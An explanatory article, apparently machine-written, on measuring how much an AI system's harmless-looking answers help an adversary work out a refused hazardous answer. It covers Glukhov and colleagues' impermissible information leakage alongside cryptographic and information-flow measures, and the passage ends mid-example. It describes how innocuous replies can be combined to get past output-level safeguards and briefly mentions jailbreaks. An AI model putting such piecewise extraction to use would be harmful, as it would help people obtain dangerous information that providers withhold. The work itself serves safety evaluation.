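# Measuring hazardous information leakage relative to what an adversary already knows

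## Why harmless answers have to be judged by what they let someone work out

In AI safety, information leakage is the amount by which an AI system's answers improve someone's ability to answer a question that the system refuses to answer. The refused question is called a hazardous or forbidden question, and the system's provider wants to keep its correct answer from certain people. The person or program trying to answer it with the system's help is called the adversary. Researchers measure leakage by comparing how well the adversary can answer the question before and after reading the system's replies. The result therefore depends on the adversary as well as on the replies, which causes most of the difficulties in the subject. The mathematics comes largely from cryptography and information theory, where researchers have made the same comparison for decades.

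The problem can arise without AI. Suppose a caller asks a locksmith's assistant for the combination of the safe in the bakery next door, and the assistant refuses. The caller then asks how the shop sets a new safe before it leaves the workshop. The assistant explains that the first dial is set to the day of delivery, the second to the month and the third to the number of bolts in the door. The caller also asks when the bakery's safe arrived and how many bolts that model has, and the assistant answers 14 March and four. The assistant gives customers answers like these every week, and none of them is a combination, but the caller can work out from them that the safe opens with 14-03-04 unless the owner has changed it.

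### Two tests of a safe reply

The assistant's replies contain no forbidden content, so the assistant would pass a check that only searches for such content. But the caller can now answer the forbidden question, so a test of what the caller can work out would show that the assistant has revealed the combination.

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) defines two threat models, each stating who the opponent is and what counts as the opponent's success. The security adversary tries to force a particular kind of output. The standard example is a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model produce text that its makers trained it to refuse. The adversary scores 1 if the output is in the set of impermissible outputs for that input and 0 otherwise, and the system is secure only if the score is 0 for every possible input. The inferential adversary tries to learn the answer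 to a hazardous question. It starts with some belief about the answer and asks the system a limited number of questions of its own choosing. Its score depends on how far the replies shift its belief towards an answer the provider wanted to withhold, regardless of what any single reply looks like.

The choice of threat model changes what an evaluator reports. According to Glukhov and colleagues, safety evaluations of language models mostly gave an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model produced an explicitly impermissible text. That rate is zero for the three questions about the safe. An evaluator concerned with an inferential adversary would instead record how likely the caller was to name the right combination before and after the conversation.

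The security test is convenient because both sides know the set of impermissible outputs, so anyone can settle a dispute by reading the transcript. The inferential test lacks this advantage, because the same transcript can be a serious leak to one reader and no leak at all to another. For some harms, the yes-or-no test is also the right one. If someone plants instructions in a document so that a model reading it carries out a task for the attacker, the harm depends on whether the model does the task, regardless of what anyone believes. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that robustness against forced outputs "provides a false sense of safety", which is a fair warning but not a reason to drop the security test. An assistant that recites the combination on request fails both tests. The example of the safe supports only the narrower claim that passing the security test is not enough.

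### Measuring what a reader learns

Putting a number on the shift in belief takes a few terms from probability, and a quiz question is enough to define them. Which of these planets has the shortest day: Venus, Mars, Jupiter or Neptune? (It is Jupiter, which turns once in just under ten hours.)

A reader who has no idea gives each option a probability of 1/4. These probabilities, held before any help arrives, are the reader's prior. The mathematician Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), measured the uncertainty in such a set of probabilities by its entropy:

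H = −Σ p log p

The uncertainty over a set of options is the sum of each option's probability times the logarithm of that probability, with the sign changed. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one flip of a fair coin. Four equally likely options give 4 × 1/4 × 2 = 2 bits, the same as two coin flips.

Now the reader learns that the giant planets spin faster than the rocky ones. This rules out Venus and Mars and leaves Jupiter and Neptune with probability 1/2 each. These revised probabilities are called the posterior. Their entropy is 1 bit, so the remark has removed one of the two bits of uncertainty.

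Entropy describes the whole set of options. The standard measure for a single option, usually the correct one, is the logarithm of the ratio of its posterior probability to its prior probability. For Jupiter that is log₂(1/2 ÷ 1/4) = 1 bit. If a further remark rules out Neptune, Jupiter goes from 1/2 to 1 and gains another bit. The total is 2 bits, the same as for a direct jump from 1/4 to 1, and this additivity is a large part of the reason for using logarithms. The log ratio can also be negative. A misleading remark that lowers Jupiter from 1/4 to 1/8 gives −1 bit. The log ratio is usually called pointwise mutual information, and Glukhov and colleagues multiply it by the posterior to get their own leakage score, impermissible information leakage.

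In the quiz so far, the drop in entropy and the log ratio agree, but they can differ because entropy measures how certain a reader is, regardless of which answer the reader favours. A reader might be 85 per cent sure of Mars and give the other three planets 5 per cent each, for an entropy of about 0.85 bits. If the reader learns that the answer isn't Mars, the other three become equally likely and the entropy rises to 1.58 bits. Yet the probability of Jupiter rises from 5 to 33 per cent, a log ratio of about 2.7 bits.

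Mutual information is the average of pointwise mutual information over the possible observations. It measures how much an observation should be expected to reduce uncertainty, before its outcome is known. For example, the reader with the uniform prior can ask an honest quizmaster one yes-or-no question. "Is it a rocky planet?" leaves two options whatever the reply, so it removes 1 bit of uncertainty. "Is it Jupiter?" removes 2 bits if the reply is yes, but the reader gives that a probability of only one quarter. If the reply is no, three options remain and about 0.42 bits are removed. The average is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.42, or roughly 0.81 bits. The question about rocky planets is therefore the better one to ask, even though only the question about Jupiter can reveal the answer outright.

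A provider choosing a general rule for what its system may say will care about the average leakage over the replies the rule allows. Someone investigating a particular conversation wants the figure for the replies the adversary actually received. An adversary who asked about Jupiter and heard "yes" gained 2 bits, although the average for that question is 0.81.

### One sentence, several readers

Suppose the quizmaster lets slip that the planet with the shortest day is also the biggest of the four. What is that sentence worth?

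Suppose the question is which of four planets has the shortest day, and the answer given is "the biggest one." A reader who knows that Jupiter is the biggest planet, but has no idea which has the shortest day, gains the full 2 bits. An astronomer gains nothing because they already gave Jupiter a probability of 1. A small child who doesn't know which planet is the biggest also gains nothing, because they can't tell that the answer means Jupiter. The answer is the same in all three cases, so leakage has to depend on both the answer and the reader.

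The same holds for a series of answers, as the safe shows. Each of its three dials runs from 00 to 99, which makes a million combinations, or about 19.9 bits for a caller who finds them all equally likely. Suppose this caller has never suspected a link between deliveries and dials. If the caller hears the date and the number of bolts first, neither gives any information about the combination, and the shop's rule then gives all 19.9 bits. If the rule comes first, it cuts the million combinations down to the possible dates times the possible numbers of bolts. With 365 dates and doors that have between two and nine bolts, that leaves 2,920 combinations, so the rule gives about 8.4 bits, the date another 8.5 and the bolts 3. The total is the same in either order, but each reply's share changes. This is a problem for any safeguard that scores replies one at a time, since the delivery date gives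 either nothing or 8.5 bits depending on what the caller has already heard, perhaps from somebody else.

Computer scientists who study leaks from software write this dependence into their definitions. The field of quantitative information flow measures how much a program's visible outputs reveal about its secret inputs, and it represents the attacker's initial partial knowledge of the secret as a prior. In *Information Leakage Games*, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2017) explain that each output turns the prior into a posterior. Leakage compares how useful the attacker's knowledge was before the program ran with how useful it is on average afterwards, either as a difference or as a ratio. Because they define a system's leakage "under a prior", a leakage figure given without one would be incomplete.

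### Perfect secrecy and semantic security

The practice of comparing what an adversary knows before and after an observation is older than quantitative information flow. It goes back to Shannon's paper, which began as a confidential report in 1946. Shannon described an enemy codebreaker's knowledge as a list of possible messages, each with a probability. He called a cipher perfectly secret if intercepting the coded text changes none of those probabilities, so that the posterior equals the prior.

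Shannon's smallest example has two possible messages, "yes" and "no", and two equally likely keys. Under key A, "yes" is sent as 0 and "no" as 1; under key B, the reverse. Suppose the enemy thinks "yes" is 90 per cent likely and then intercepts a 0. A "yes" produces a 0 half the time, and so does a "no". By Bayes' theorem, the new probability of "yes" is 0.9 × 0.5 divided by (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5), which is still 0.9. The probability stays unchanged for any starting belief, and Shannon's definition of perfect secrecy requires this. Perfect secrecy therefore does not depend on what the enemy already believes, but it requires at least as many keys as there are possible messages.

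Weaker ciphers show how pieces that reveal nothing individually can reveal a message together. Shannon took a passage starting at a random point in a book, shifted every letter the same unknown number of places along the alphabet, and calculated the probability an enemy would assign to each possible reading after each intercepted letter. The first letter leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the cipher is perfectly secure for a single letter. The true reading had a probability of about 4 per cent after two letters, 11 per cent after three and 37 per cent after four, when a wrong reading was still more likely at 63 per cent. The fifth letter identified the true reading.

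Shannon was uneasy about where the priors come from. He wrote that they are clear enough for dice and urns and close to meaningless for an intercepted message between Martian invaders, and that most practical cases fall somewhere in between. He reasoned that only extreme errors in the priors would affect the results much, because the number of possible messages grows exponentially and the measures are logarithmic. This reasoning is much weaker for a hazardous question with a handful of candidate answers. In the planet quiz, assuming a reader's prior was 1/4 when it was really 1/2 doubles the measured leakage of a remark that settles the question.

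Shannon's adversary also has unlimited computing power, which no real adversary has. Goldwasser and Micali (1984), in *Probabilistic Encryption*, limited the adversary's computing power and required that anything it can feasibly compute about a message from the ciphertext (the encrypted text), it could also have computed without the ciphertext. They named this property semantic security and explained it through guessing games. In the baseline game, the adversary guesses a fact about a randomly chosen message without seeing anything, and its best strategy is to name the most probable value every time. In the real game, the adversary chooses which fact to guess and sees the encrypted message. The scheme is semantically secure if the adversary is no more likely to win the real game than the baseline game.

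Goldwasser and Micali were thinking of card games played over the telephone, and a playing card shows why the baseline matters. An adversary who sees an encrypted card and guesses "not an ace" will be right 12 times out of 13, or 92 per cent of the time. This is no evidence of a leak, because the guess would be right just as often without seeing the encrypted card. The baseline for guessing the card's colour is 50 per cent, so a success rate of 60 per cent would be alarming.

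The ciphertext in their scheme still determines the message completely, because the legitimate recipient has to be able to decode it. An adversary with unlimited time could therefore recover the whole message, but a realistic one learns nothing useful. In *On the Foundations of Cryptography*, Goldreich (2019) links classical cryptography to information theory and modern cryptography to the theory of how hard problems are to compute. He adds that a designer should make assumptions only about the adversary's computing ability, not about its strategy. Like the realistic adversary, the child in the planet quiz had a sentence that settled the question but could not work out the answer from it.

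Privacy researchers also had to learn that pieces of information can reveal more when combined. Data holders removed names and other identifiers from their records and considered the people in them anonymous. Others then re-identified individuals using unusual combinations of the remaining attributes, along with background information from elsewhere. Researchers responded with differential privacy, which adds controlled noise so that no one person's data can noticeably change a published result. Glukhov and colleagues present the inferential adversary as an attempt to bring about the same change of view in AI safety.

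The analogy with encryption is limited because a cipher doesn't have to serve the eavesdropper, so it can aim to give them no gain at all. An AI system is meant to answer questions, and the same question about delivery dates may come from an adversary or from a baker waiting for a van. Glukhov and colleagues prove that a cap on expected leakage also caps how much an honest user can learn, except where the honest user's question has little to do with the hazardous one or the replies make the adversary more confident in a harmless answer. It is also harder to establish what an adversary could work out without the system's answers, because a hazardous fact may be in a library or on the web, whereas a randomly chosen key is known only to the people who hold it. A provider that wants its system to be useful will have to tolerate some leakage, and to decide how much, it needs a score that gives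 sensible values for partial leakage.

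## Leakage as information gained about the forbidden answer

Glukhov and colleagues propose impermissible information leakage (IIL) as such a score. For a question with one forbidden answer, computing it requires only the adversary's prior and posterior probabilities for that answer.

IIL = posterior × log (posterior ÷ prior)

The general definition has more parts because a question can have several forbidden answers and a system can reply in many ways. Each part involves a choice that an evaluator could make differently, and a few of these choices have odd consequences.

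### Which answers are forbidden

The definition starts from a set of questions that a malicious adversary wants to answer. For each question q, Glukhov and colleagues define a set A_q of impermissible answers. An answer belongs to A_q if the question and the answer together contain knowledge that is dangerous or otherwise undesirable for an individual to have. The definition includes the question because an answer alone may mean nothing. For example, "14-03-04" is an impermissible answer to "What opens the bakery's safe?" but an ordinary answer to "On what date did the bakery open?"

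For an inferential adversary, A_q is a list of conclusions that the adversary might reach, so it need not include any of the system's replies.

The adversary's score for a conversation h is a sum over the forbidden answers:

s(q, h) = Σ p(a | h, q) × log [ p(a | h, q) ÷ p(a | q) ], for every a in A_q

Here p(a | q) is the adversary's prior for answer a, and p(a | h, q) is the posterior after the exchanges in h. In a multiple-choice quiz with one correct option, A_q contains only that option, so the sum has a single term, which is the IIL formula above.

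Glukhov and colleagues define the adversary's goal as choosing questions that maximize this score. An adversary in the planet quiz couldn't do this, because computing the score requires knowing which answer is in A_q, and an adversary who knew that wouldn't need to ask anything. The score makes more sense as a measure for the evaluator, who has the answer key.

### Why the logarithm has a weight in front of it

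The simplest way to score an adversary is by accuracy, meaning whether their top answer went from wrong to right. But accuracy doesn't measure changes in confidence. Suppose a reader gives Mars a probability of 85 per cent and the correct answer, Jupiter, 5 per cent, and a hint changes these to 50 and 45 per cent. Accuracy stays the same because the reader would still answer "Mars", even though they now consider Jupiter nine times as likely as before.

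The usual remedy in machine learning is cross-entropy, which, when there is one correct answer, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reader gives it. The drop in cross-entropy from "before" to "after" equals the log ratio of posterior to prior, so the hint about Jupiter scores log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits.

Glukhov and colleagues object that the plain log ratio can give very different leaks the same score. Suppose one adversary's belief in the forbidden answer rises from 0.1 to 0.9, and another's from 0.001 to 0.009. Both beliefs grow ninefold, so both leaks score 3.17 bits, even though the first adversary is now nearly sure of the answer and the second still gives it less than a 1% chance. Multiplying each log ratio by the posterior gives the first leak 0.9 × 3.17 = 2.85 bits and the second 0.009 × 3.17 = 0.029 bits.

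Linguists encountered the same flaw when they used the log ratio to identify words that belong together. *From Frequency to Meaning* (2010), a survey of statistical models of word meaning, describes the measure as "biased towards infrequent events". If two words occur only together, their log ratio is log (1 ÷ p), where p is how often they occur, so the rarest such pairs score highest. *Beneath (or beyond) the surface* (2020), a search for recurring chord patterns in music, uses nearly the same repair as Glukhov and colleagues. It multiplies the log ratio by the pattern's observed probability and acknowledges that this is a heuristic.

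The weight in IIL is somewhat better justified. Summing posterior × log (posterior ÷ prior) over every possible answer gives the relative entropy between the new beliefs and the old ones, a standard measure of how far beliefs have moved. IIL is the forbidden answer's term in that sum.

### Trying the formula on easy and awkward cases

The table gives the plain log ratio and the IIL, both in bits, for nine changes of belief.

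| Prior | Posterior | Log ratio | IIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 3.17 | 2.85 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 3.17 | 0.029 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 0.01 | 0.3 | 4.91 | 1.47 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | −1.32 | −0.13 |
| 0.25 | 0.01 | −4.64 | −0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0 | minus infinity | 0 |

The first two rows give the results one would hope for. A reader who goes from a blind guess among four options to certainty gains 2 bits, while one who was already 90 per cent sure gains very little. The highest possible score for a question is log (1 ÷ prior), so it depends on how much the adversary had left to learn. The maximum is 2 bits for the planet quiz and 19.9 bits for a safe with a million equally likely combinations.

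The fifth and sixth rows are more debatable. An adversary who goes from 1 per cent to 30 per cent scores almost twice as much as one who goes from 50 to 90. The score still favours unlikely answers, though less than it would without the weight. Someone who has only one try at the safe before an alarm goes off would surely prefer the second improvement, which adds 40 percentage points to their chances, to the first, which adds 29.

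The last three rows are the strangest, because the score falls below zero and then rises again as the adversary becomes more misled. Calculus shows that, for a given prior, the IIL is lowest when the posterior is the prior divided by e, or about 37 per cent of it. The IIL is then about −0.53 times the prior. With a prior of 0.25, the minimum is −0.133 bits at a posterior of 0.092, so a fall from 0.25 to 0.1 already gives close to the lowest possible score. If the adversary then loses the remaining belief in the right answer, the shrinking posterior brings the product back to zero, so an adversary who is certain that the answer is Venus gets the same score as one who learned nothing.

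In *Quantifying imperfect cognition via achieved information gain*, Enßlin (2025) measures imperfect reasoning by taking the information a perfect update would have brought and subtracting the information still missing after the actual one. If the truth is known for certain, the difference is the plain log ratio for the true answer. Someone completely misinformed about a coin, who gives the true outcome zero probability, therefore scores minus infinity. Enßlin defends this score by arguing that no Bayesian update can raise a probability from zero, so no finite amount of evidence would correct the person.

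Which behaviour is better depends on the use. A provider worried about harm may not mind that the score returns to zero, since an adversary who is certain of a wrong combination won't open the safe. A score of minus infinity would also make any average that included it minus infinity. But the return to zero can hide a loss of accuracy. Suppose an adversary faces many quiz questions, with a prior of 0.25 on the right answer to each. One system makes them certain of the right answer to half the questions and certain of a wrong answer to the rest. Another system also teaches them half the answers but leaves their beliefs about the other half unchanged. Both systems average 1 bit of IIL per question, but the adversary can expect to score 50 per cent on the quiz with the first system's help and 62.5 per cent with the second's. Reporting the average posterior on the right answer next to the average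 IIL would show the difference.

The weight also causes a problem when an evaluator scores replies one at a time. Plain log ratios add up, so going from 1/4 to 1 gives the same total with or without a stop at 1/2. IIL gives 0.5 for the first step and 1 for the second, a total of 1.5, but 2 for the direct jump. The gap is much larger in the safe example. If the caller hears the shop's rule, then the delivery date, then the number of bolts, the belief in the right combination goes from one in a million to 1 in 2,920, then to 1 in 8, and then to certainty. The three replies score about 0.003, 1.06 and 3 bits, or about 4.1 bits in total, while the conversation as a whole scores 19.9. An evaluator who uses IIL therefore has to compare the beliefs at the start of the conversation with those at the end.

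Neuroscientists have had similar trouble measuring how much information a single stimulus, rather than a whole set, shares with a nerve cell's response. Bezzi (2018), in *Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus*, compared four definitions and concluded that none keeps all the properties that make mutual information attractive. One definition is never negative and another is additive, but none is both. For a single conversation, IIL can be negative and is not additive.

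### Averaging over the replies a system might give

A system may answer the same question differently each time, so a provider would like to know the leakage to expect before the conversation takes place. Expected IIL is the adversary's score for each possible conversation, multiplied by the probability of that conversation and added up:

Expected IIL = Σ P(h) × s(q, h), for every possible conversation h

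The formula for mutual information is the same as the one for expected IIL, except that its inner sum runs over every possible answer to the question instead of only the forbidden ones.

Glukhov and colleagues leave out the other answers because a provider only cares if the adversary grows more confident in a forbidden one. Suppose a caller asks how to get into the bakery's safe and becomes convinced that the only way is to ask the baker. The caller may have been very uncertain before, so the mutual information could be high enough to exceed a limit set by the provider, who would then have to count the conversation as a failure. The same could happen if the caller became certain of a wrong combination. Neither outcome counts as leakage under expected IIL.

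In the planet quiz, mutual information and expected IIL rank two questions in opposite orders. Suppose Jupiter is the forbidden answer and the reader again has one yes-or-no question. "Is it a rocky planet?" has mutual information of 1 bit. The reader expects a yes half the time, which lowers Jupiter's probability to zero and gives an IIL of 0. The reader expects a no the other half of the time, which raises Jupiter's probability to 1/2 and gives an IIL of 0.5. The expected IIL is therefore 0.25 bits. "Is it Jupiter?" has lower mutual information, 0.81 bits, but a higher expected IIL of 0.25 × 2, or 0.5 bits. The remaining 0.31 bits of mutual information come from the three wrong planets, each of which becomes a little more likely if the reply is no.

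A reader who doesn't know the answer would still do better to choose questions by mutual information. "Is it Jupiter?" scores higher on expected IIL only because the evaluator already knows that Jupiter is the protected answer.

Averaging also makes the step-by-step total equal the direct score. Suppose the reader has just learned that the planet is a giant, which scored 0.5 bits, and now asks whether it is Jupiter. If the reply is yes, the step-by-step total is 1.5 bits and the direct score is 2. If the reply is no, the total is 0.5 and the direct score is 0. The reader thinks the two replies equally likely, so both methods average 1 bit. Glukhov and colleagues prove that this holds for expected IIL in general. The result is little help to someone investigating a particular conversation with a truthful system, because the system would always answer yes and the two scores would differ by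 half a bit.

They also prove that expected IIL is never negative, even though the score for one conversation can be. The proof uses a single joint probability distribution for the adversary's beliefs and the system's replies. This amounts to assuming that the adversary is right about how often the system gives each reply, and the proof depends heavily on that assumption.

In a simple example, a coin has landed heads, "heads" is the forbidden answer, and the adversary gives it a probability of 1/2. The adversary thinks the assistant is right about coins 80 per cent of the time. If the assistant says "heads", the adversary's probability of heads rises to 0.8, for an IIL of 0.54 bits, and if it says "tails", that probability falls to 0.2, for an IIL of −0.26 bits.

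- If the adversary expects each reply half the time, the average is 0.14 bits.
- If the assistant really is right 80 per cent of the time, it says "heads" 80 per cent of the time and the average is 0.38 bits.
- If the assistant is right only a quarter of the time, the average is −0.06 bits.

The adversary's beliefs are the same in all three cases. Gureckis Lab's *A Note About Negative Information* (2021), written about experiments on human learning, makes the same distinction between "subjective" and "empirical" information gain. Empirical gain can be negative even on average if the prior matches the data poorly. Expected IIL is defined using the system's own reply probabilities, so an evaluator who estimates it by running the system many times measures empirical gain, and the proof does not guarantee its sign.

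### What the definition takes for granted

To compute any of these scores, an evaluator needs a list of possible answers. Multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions come with one. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), for example, models leakage as a game in which the adversary must infer whether a hidden fact is 0 or 1. An adversary who starts out giving each value a 50 per cent chance can't gain more than 1 bit.

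The list of possible answers affects the result even if the secret stays the same. Suppose an evaluator offers the caller four combinations, one of them correct, and asks which opens the safe. The caller now has a prior of 1/4, and learning the combination provides 2 bits of information instead of 19.9. The caller could also identify the combination by ruling out the three wrong options, which would not help with a real safe that has a million combinations. Multiple-choice scores are fine for comparing two systems on the same questions, but they are a much weaker guide to how much either system would help someone who had to find the answer without a list of options.

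Measuring leakage is harder when the forbidden answer is a procedure, such as the recipe for the bakery's rye loaf. The general definition allows for this, since A_q can be the set of all texts that contain a working version of the recipe. But nobody can write out that set or add up an adversary's probabilities over it.

Even if somebody could, the sum would depend on the wording. Suppose the adversary gives a probability of 0.25 to a correct recipe in grams, 0.25 to the same recipe in ounces, and 0.5 to recipes that don't work. A reply then persuades the adversary that the bakery measures in grams, so the first probability rises to 0.5 and the second falls to 0. The score is 0.5 × log₂ 2 + 0 = 0.5 bits, even though the adversary's total belief in the right recipe is still 0.5 and the reply revealed only the units. If the evaluator first groups the two versions as a single answer, the score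 is zero. By the log-sum inequality, grouping equivalent answers can never raise the score, so a sum over separate wordings tends to overstate what the adversary learned. Grouping solves this problem, but someone then has to judge which texts count as the same recipe.

Partial knowledge raises a different difficulty. Suppose the recipe has ten steps with four plausible options each, which makes about a million possible recipes, or 20 bits. An adversary who learns five of the steps improves their chance of guessing the recipe from one in a million to about one in a thousand, and the IIL is about 0.01 bits. Learning nine steps gives 4.5 bits. Giving so little weight to partial knowledge seems right for a combination lock, which won't open with half the digits, but wrong for bread. A loaf made with one wrong step may be nearly as good as the original, yet the formula only counts whether its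 recipe is in A_q.

An evaluator can make the probabilities easy to measure by turning the recipe into multiple-choice questions, such as how long the dough should rest. But these questions don't test whether the adversary can put the steps in the right order and notice when something has gone wrong, which may be most of what there is to know about a procedure.

The evaluator also has to decide which answers are forbidden, and reasonable people will disagree. One reviewer at the locksmith's may want to protect only the bakery's combination, while another may also want to protect the shop's rule for setting safes, since it helps with every safe the shop sells. When the caller is told the rule, the IIL is the 0.003 bits calculated above if only the combination is forbidden. If the rule is forbidden too, and the caller had given it one chance in a hundred beforehand and is now sure of it, the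 IIL is 6.6 bits. Both figures are correct, so a leakage figure needs to come with the list of answers that the evaluator treated as forbidden.

Finally, the formula requires the adversary's probabilities. For a language model answering a multiple-choice question, Glukhov and colleagues can use the probabilities the model gives to each option as its next word. A person has to state theirs, and people are not good at telling small probabilities apart. Someone who ends up certain of the answer gains 6.6 bits if they had first put it at 1 per cent, and 10 bits if they had put it at 0.1 per cent. If they had said "no chance at all", the prior is zero and the formula gives infinity. The plain log ratio has the same problem, since weighting by the posterior makes no difference when the posterior is 1.

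*A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) identifies a weakness in the traditional definition of leakage from a single output, which is that the adversary's prior belief both guides the adversary's guess and serves as the baseline for judging that guess.

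## What the adversary believes and what is true

A program holds one of three secrets, 00, 10 or 11. It prints *a* if the secret is 00 and *b* otherwise. An adversary who has read the program starts by giving the secrets probabilities of 7/8, 1/16 and 1/16 respectively. The program prints *b*, which rules out 00, so the adversary now gives 10 and 11 a probability of 1/2 each.

This adversary has learned something, since they now know for certain that the secret begins with a 1, but their entropy has risen from 0.67 bits to 1 bit. The traditional definition of leakage for a single run of a program is the drop in uncertainty, which here is −0.33 bits. In *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*, Soares, Alvim and Fernandes take this example from earlier work by Bielova and treat the negative figure as an error in the definition. The planet reader who was 85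 per cent sure of Mars also learned something and became more uncertain overall.

The error is easy to miss because it disappears on average. Before the run, the adversary expects an *a* with probability 7/8, and an *a* would remove all 0.67 bits of uncertainty. Averaged over both outputs, the leak is 0.54 bits, which is a sensible figure for someone deciding in advance whether the program is safe to run. But someone monitoring a particular run to decide whether to stop it would be misled, because their meter would fall just when the adversary learned the most.

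### Measuring the distance from the truth

*Belief in Information Flow* (Clarkson, Myers and Schneider, 2005) describes the same problem with a password checker. The password is A, B or C. A usually reliable informant has told the attacker that it is A, so the attacker gives A a probability of 0.98 and B and C 0.01 each. But the password is C. The attacker tries A, the checker rejects it, and the attacker now thinks B and C are equally likely. The entropy of the attacker's belief has risen from 0.16 bits to 1 bit, so the "leak", measured as the reduction in entropy, is −0.84 bits.

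They find two faults in the traditional measure. It ignores accuracy, and this attacker was nearly certain but wrong. It also uses the uncertainty of an unspecified observer who knows how likely each secret really is, whereas a real attacker has only their own opinion, which may come from a bad informant. They instead measure how far the attacker's belief is from the truth before and after the run, and count the reduction in that distance as the flow of information.

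The distance they use is relative entropy, here between the attacker's belief and a distribution that gives the real secret a probability of 1. All the terms for wrong secrets drop out, and the distance is the logarithm of 1 ÷ (the probability that the attacker gives the real secret). The flow is then

log (1 ÷ prior) − log (1 ÷ posterior) = log (posterior ÷ prior)

This is the log ratio that Glukhov and colleagues later multiplied by the posterior. The attacker starts 6.64 bits from the truth and ends 1 bit from it, so the flow is 5.64 bits. If the password had been A, the guess would have succeeded and the flow would have been only 0.03 bits, which seems right because the attacker was already almost sure of A.

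A negative flow now means that the attacker's belief has become less accurate. Clarkson, Myers and Schneider (2009), in a longer version of the work, prove that a deterministic program, one that always gives the same output for the same input, can't misinform an attacker. Its output rules out some secrets and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. The real secret is among those left, so its probability can't fall.

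The proof doesn't cover a checker that sometimes gives the wrong verdict. Hussein (2012), in *Refining a Quantitative Information Flow Metric*, considers one that errs one time in a hundred. Suppose an attacker who thinks the three passwords equally likely types the right one and the checker wrongly rejects it. Their belief in the right password drops from 33 per cent to about 0.5 per cent, which is a flow of −6.05 bits. An AI system resembles this checker more than the reliable one, because it can answer the same question differently each time and some of its answers are wrong. The adversary usually doesn't know how often it is wrong.

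### A leak larger than the secret

The 5.64-bit leak seems too large, because learning which of three passwords is correct gives only 1.58 bits of information to someone who has no idea which it is.

According to Hussein, Clarkson and colleagues answer that the attacker's belief was worse than having no idea, and that correcting a worse belief takes more information. Hussein doesn't accept this and asks where the additional information is supposed to come from. There is also a practical problem with a leak larger than the secret. If 3 bits of a 10-bit secret have leaked, one would like to conclude that the attacker has 7 bits, or 128 possibilities, left to search, but that subtraction makes no sense when the leak exceeds the size of the secret.

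Hussein's alternative keeps every score within the size of the secret:

size × [log (1 + posterior) − log (1 + prior)]

For the password, this gives 0.90 bits. But the fix has drawbacks. In the planet quiz, a reader who goes from a blind guess among four options to certainty would score 1.36 bits instead of 2. The same change in belief also scores higher when there are more options. A rise from 0.01 to 0.5 scores 1.1 bits on a four-option question and 11.4 bits on a safe with a million combinations.

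The original measure has a simpler reading, in which each bit doubles the probability that the attacker assigns to the truth. The 5.64 bits correspond to the fiftyfold rise from 0.01 to 0.5. On this reading, Clarkson and colleagues have the stronger argument, because the size of a secret is how far someone with no opinion is from the truth, and a misinformed person starts further away.

IIL gives oversized scores for the same reason. If an adversary's belief in the right answer to a four-option question rises from 0.01 to 0.9, the IIL is 0.9 × log₂ 90, or 5.8 bits, although the question is worth only 2 bits. The weight in front of the logarithm barely reduces the score, because the posterior is close to 1.

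When an evaluator averages over many questions, correcting one confident mistake counts for almost as much as giving complete answers to three questions that the adversary knew nothing about. Glukhov and colleagues leave out questions on which the adversary's starting entropy is 0.5 or less, partly to remove outliers. This excludes questions on which the adversary is 97 per cent sure of one wrong answer. If the adversary instead gives two wrong answers 49 per cent each and the right answer a prior of 0.01, the entropy is just over 1 bit and the question is kept.

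An evaluator could borrow a restriction from Clarkson and colleagues, who allow only "admissible" beliefs. These give every possibility at least some fixed fraction of an equal share. They wanted to prevent infinite distances, but a floor on the prior also limits the largest score. With a floor of one tenth of an equal share, an adversary must give each option in a four-option question a probability of at least 0.025, so no score can exceed 5.3 bits. The choice of one tenth would be arbitrary, and a different floor would give a different maximum.

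### Separating belief from the baseline

The measure of Clarkson and colleagues requires knowing the true answer for certain, but often the best available knowledge is less definite. For example, if one owner in ten changes the combination after delivery, the locksmith can say only that 14-03-04 opens the bakery's safe with probability 0.9.

Soares and colleagues therefore score the adversary against a baseline, which is whatever distribution over the secrets is closest to the truth. The baseline can be certain, as in the password example, or spread over several possibilities. They illustrate this with Bob and Alice, who share a goal. Bob has seen nothing and acts on the prior, while Alice has seen the program's output and acts on the posterior. Alice uses her own probabilities to work out how well each of their chosen actions would do, and the leakage is the difference.

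In the three-secret program, suppose each person announces a probability for every secret and receives a penalty of log(1/p), where p is the probability they gave the real one. Someone who announces their true beliefs expects a penalty equal to the entropy of those beliefs. Alice knows that the secret is 10 or 11. Bob gave each of those a probability of 1/16, so Alice expects his penalty to be 4 bits and her own to be 1 bit. The leakage is the difference, 3 bits, instead of −0.33.

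Other goals work the same way. If Bob and Alice each get one guess, the traditional calculation compares Bob's 7/8 chance of being right with Alice's 1/2 and gives a leak of −0.375. But Bob would guess 00, which Alice knows to be impossible. Given what she knows, his chance is 0 and hers is 1/2, so the leak is 0.5.

The new definition doesn't change the average leakage. Printing *a* now scores 0.19 bits and printing *b* scores 3 bits, which average to 0.54 bits when weighted by 7/8 and 1/8, the same as before. Soares and colleagues prove that their measure always agrees with the traditional one when averaged over all outputs.

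They also prove that two basic requirements hold for a single output. The first, known as non-interference, is that a system leaks nothing if it prints the same thing whatever the secret is. The second, which they call single-step monotonicity, is that leakage is never negative if Alice's posterior is the baseline. This holds because no action can do better, by Alice's own probabilities, than the one she would choose.

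The second guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because it nearly follows from the definition. The leakage from Alice to Bob would also be positive if Bob's prior were the baseline. A positive figure is therefore not evidence that Alice knows more than Bob, and the analyst needs another reason to think so. Soares and colleagues require that Bob's information be a reduced or scrambled version of Alice's. In the extreme case, Bob has seen no output at all.

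### When a third person knows more

The guarantee can fail when a third person is better informed than both people being compared. Soares and colleagues show this with a database that holds the answer to a yes-or-no question. Its operators protect the answer by releasing the true one with probability 2/3 and the opposite one otherwise. Carol, who starts with no opinion, sees a "yes" and then believes "yes" with probability 2/3.

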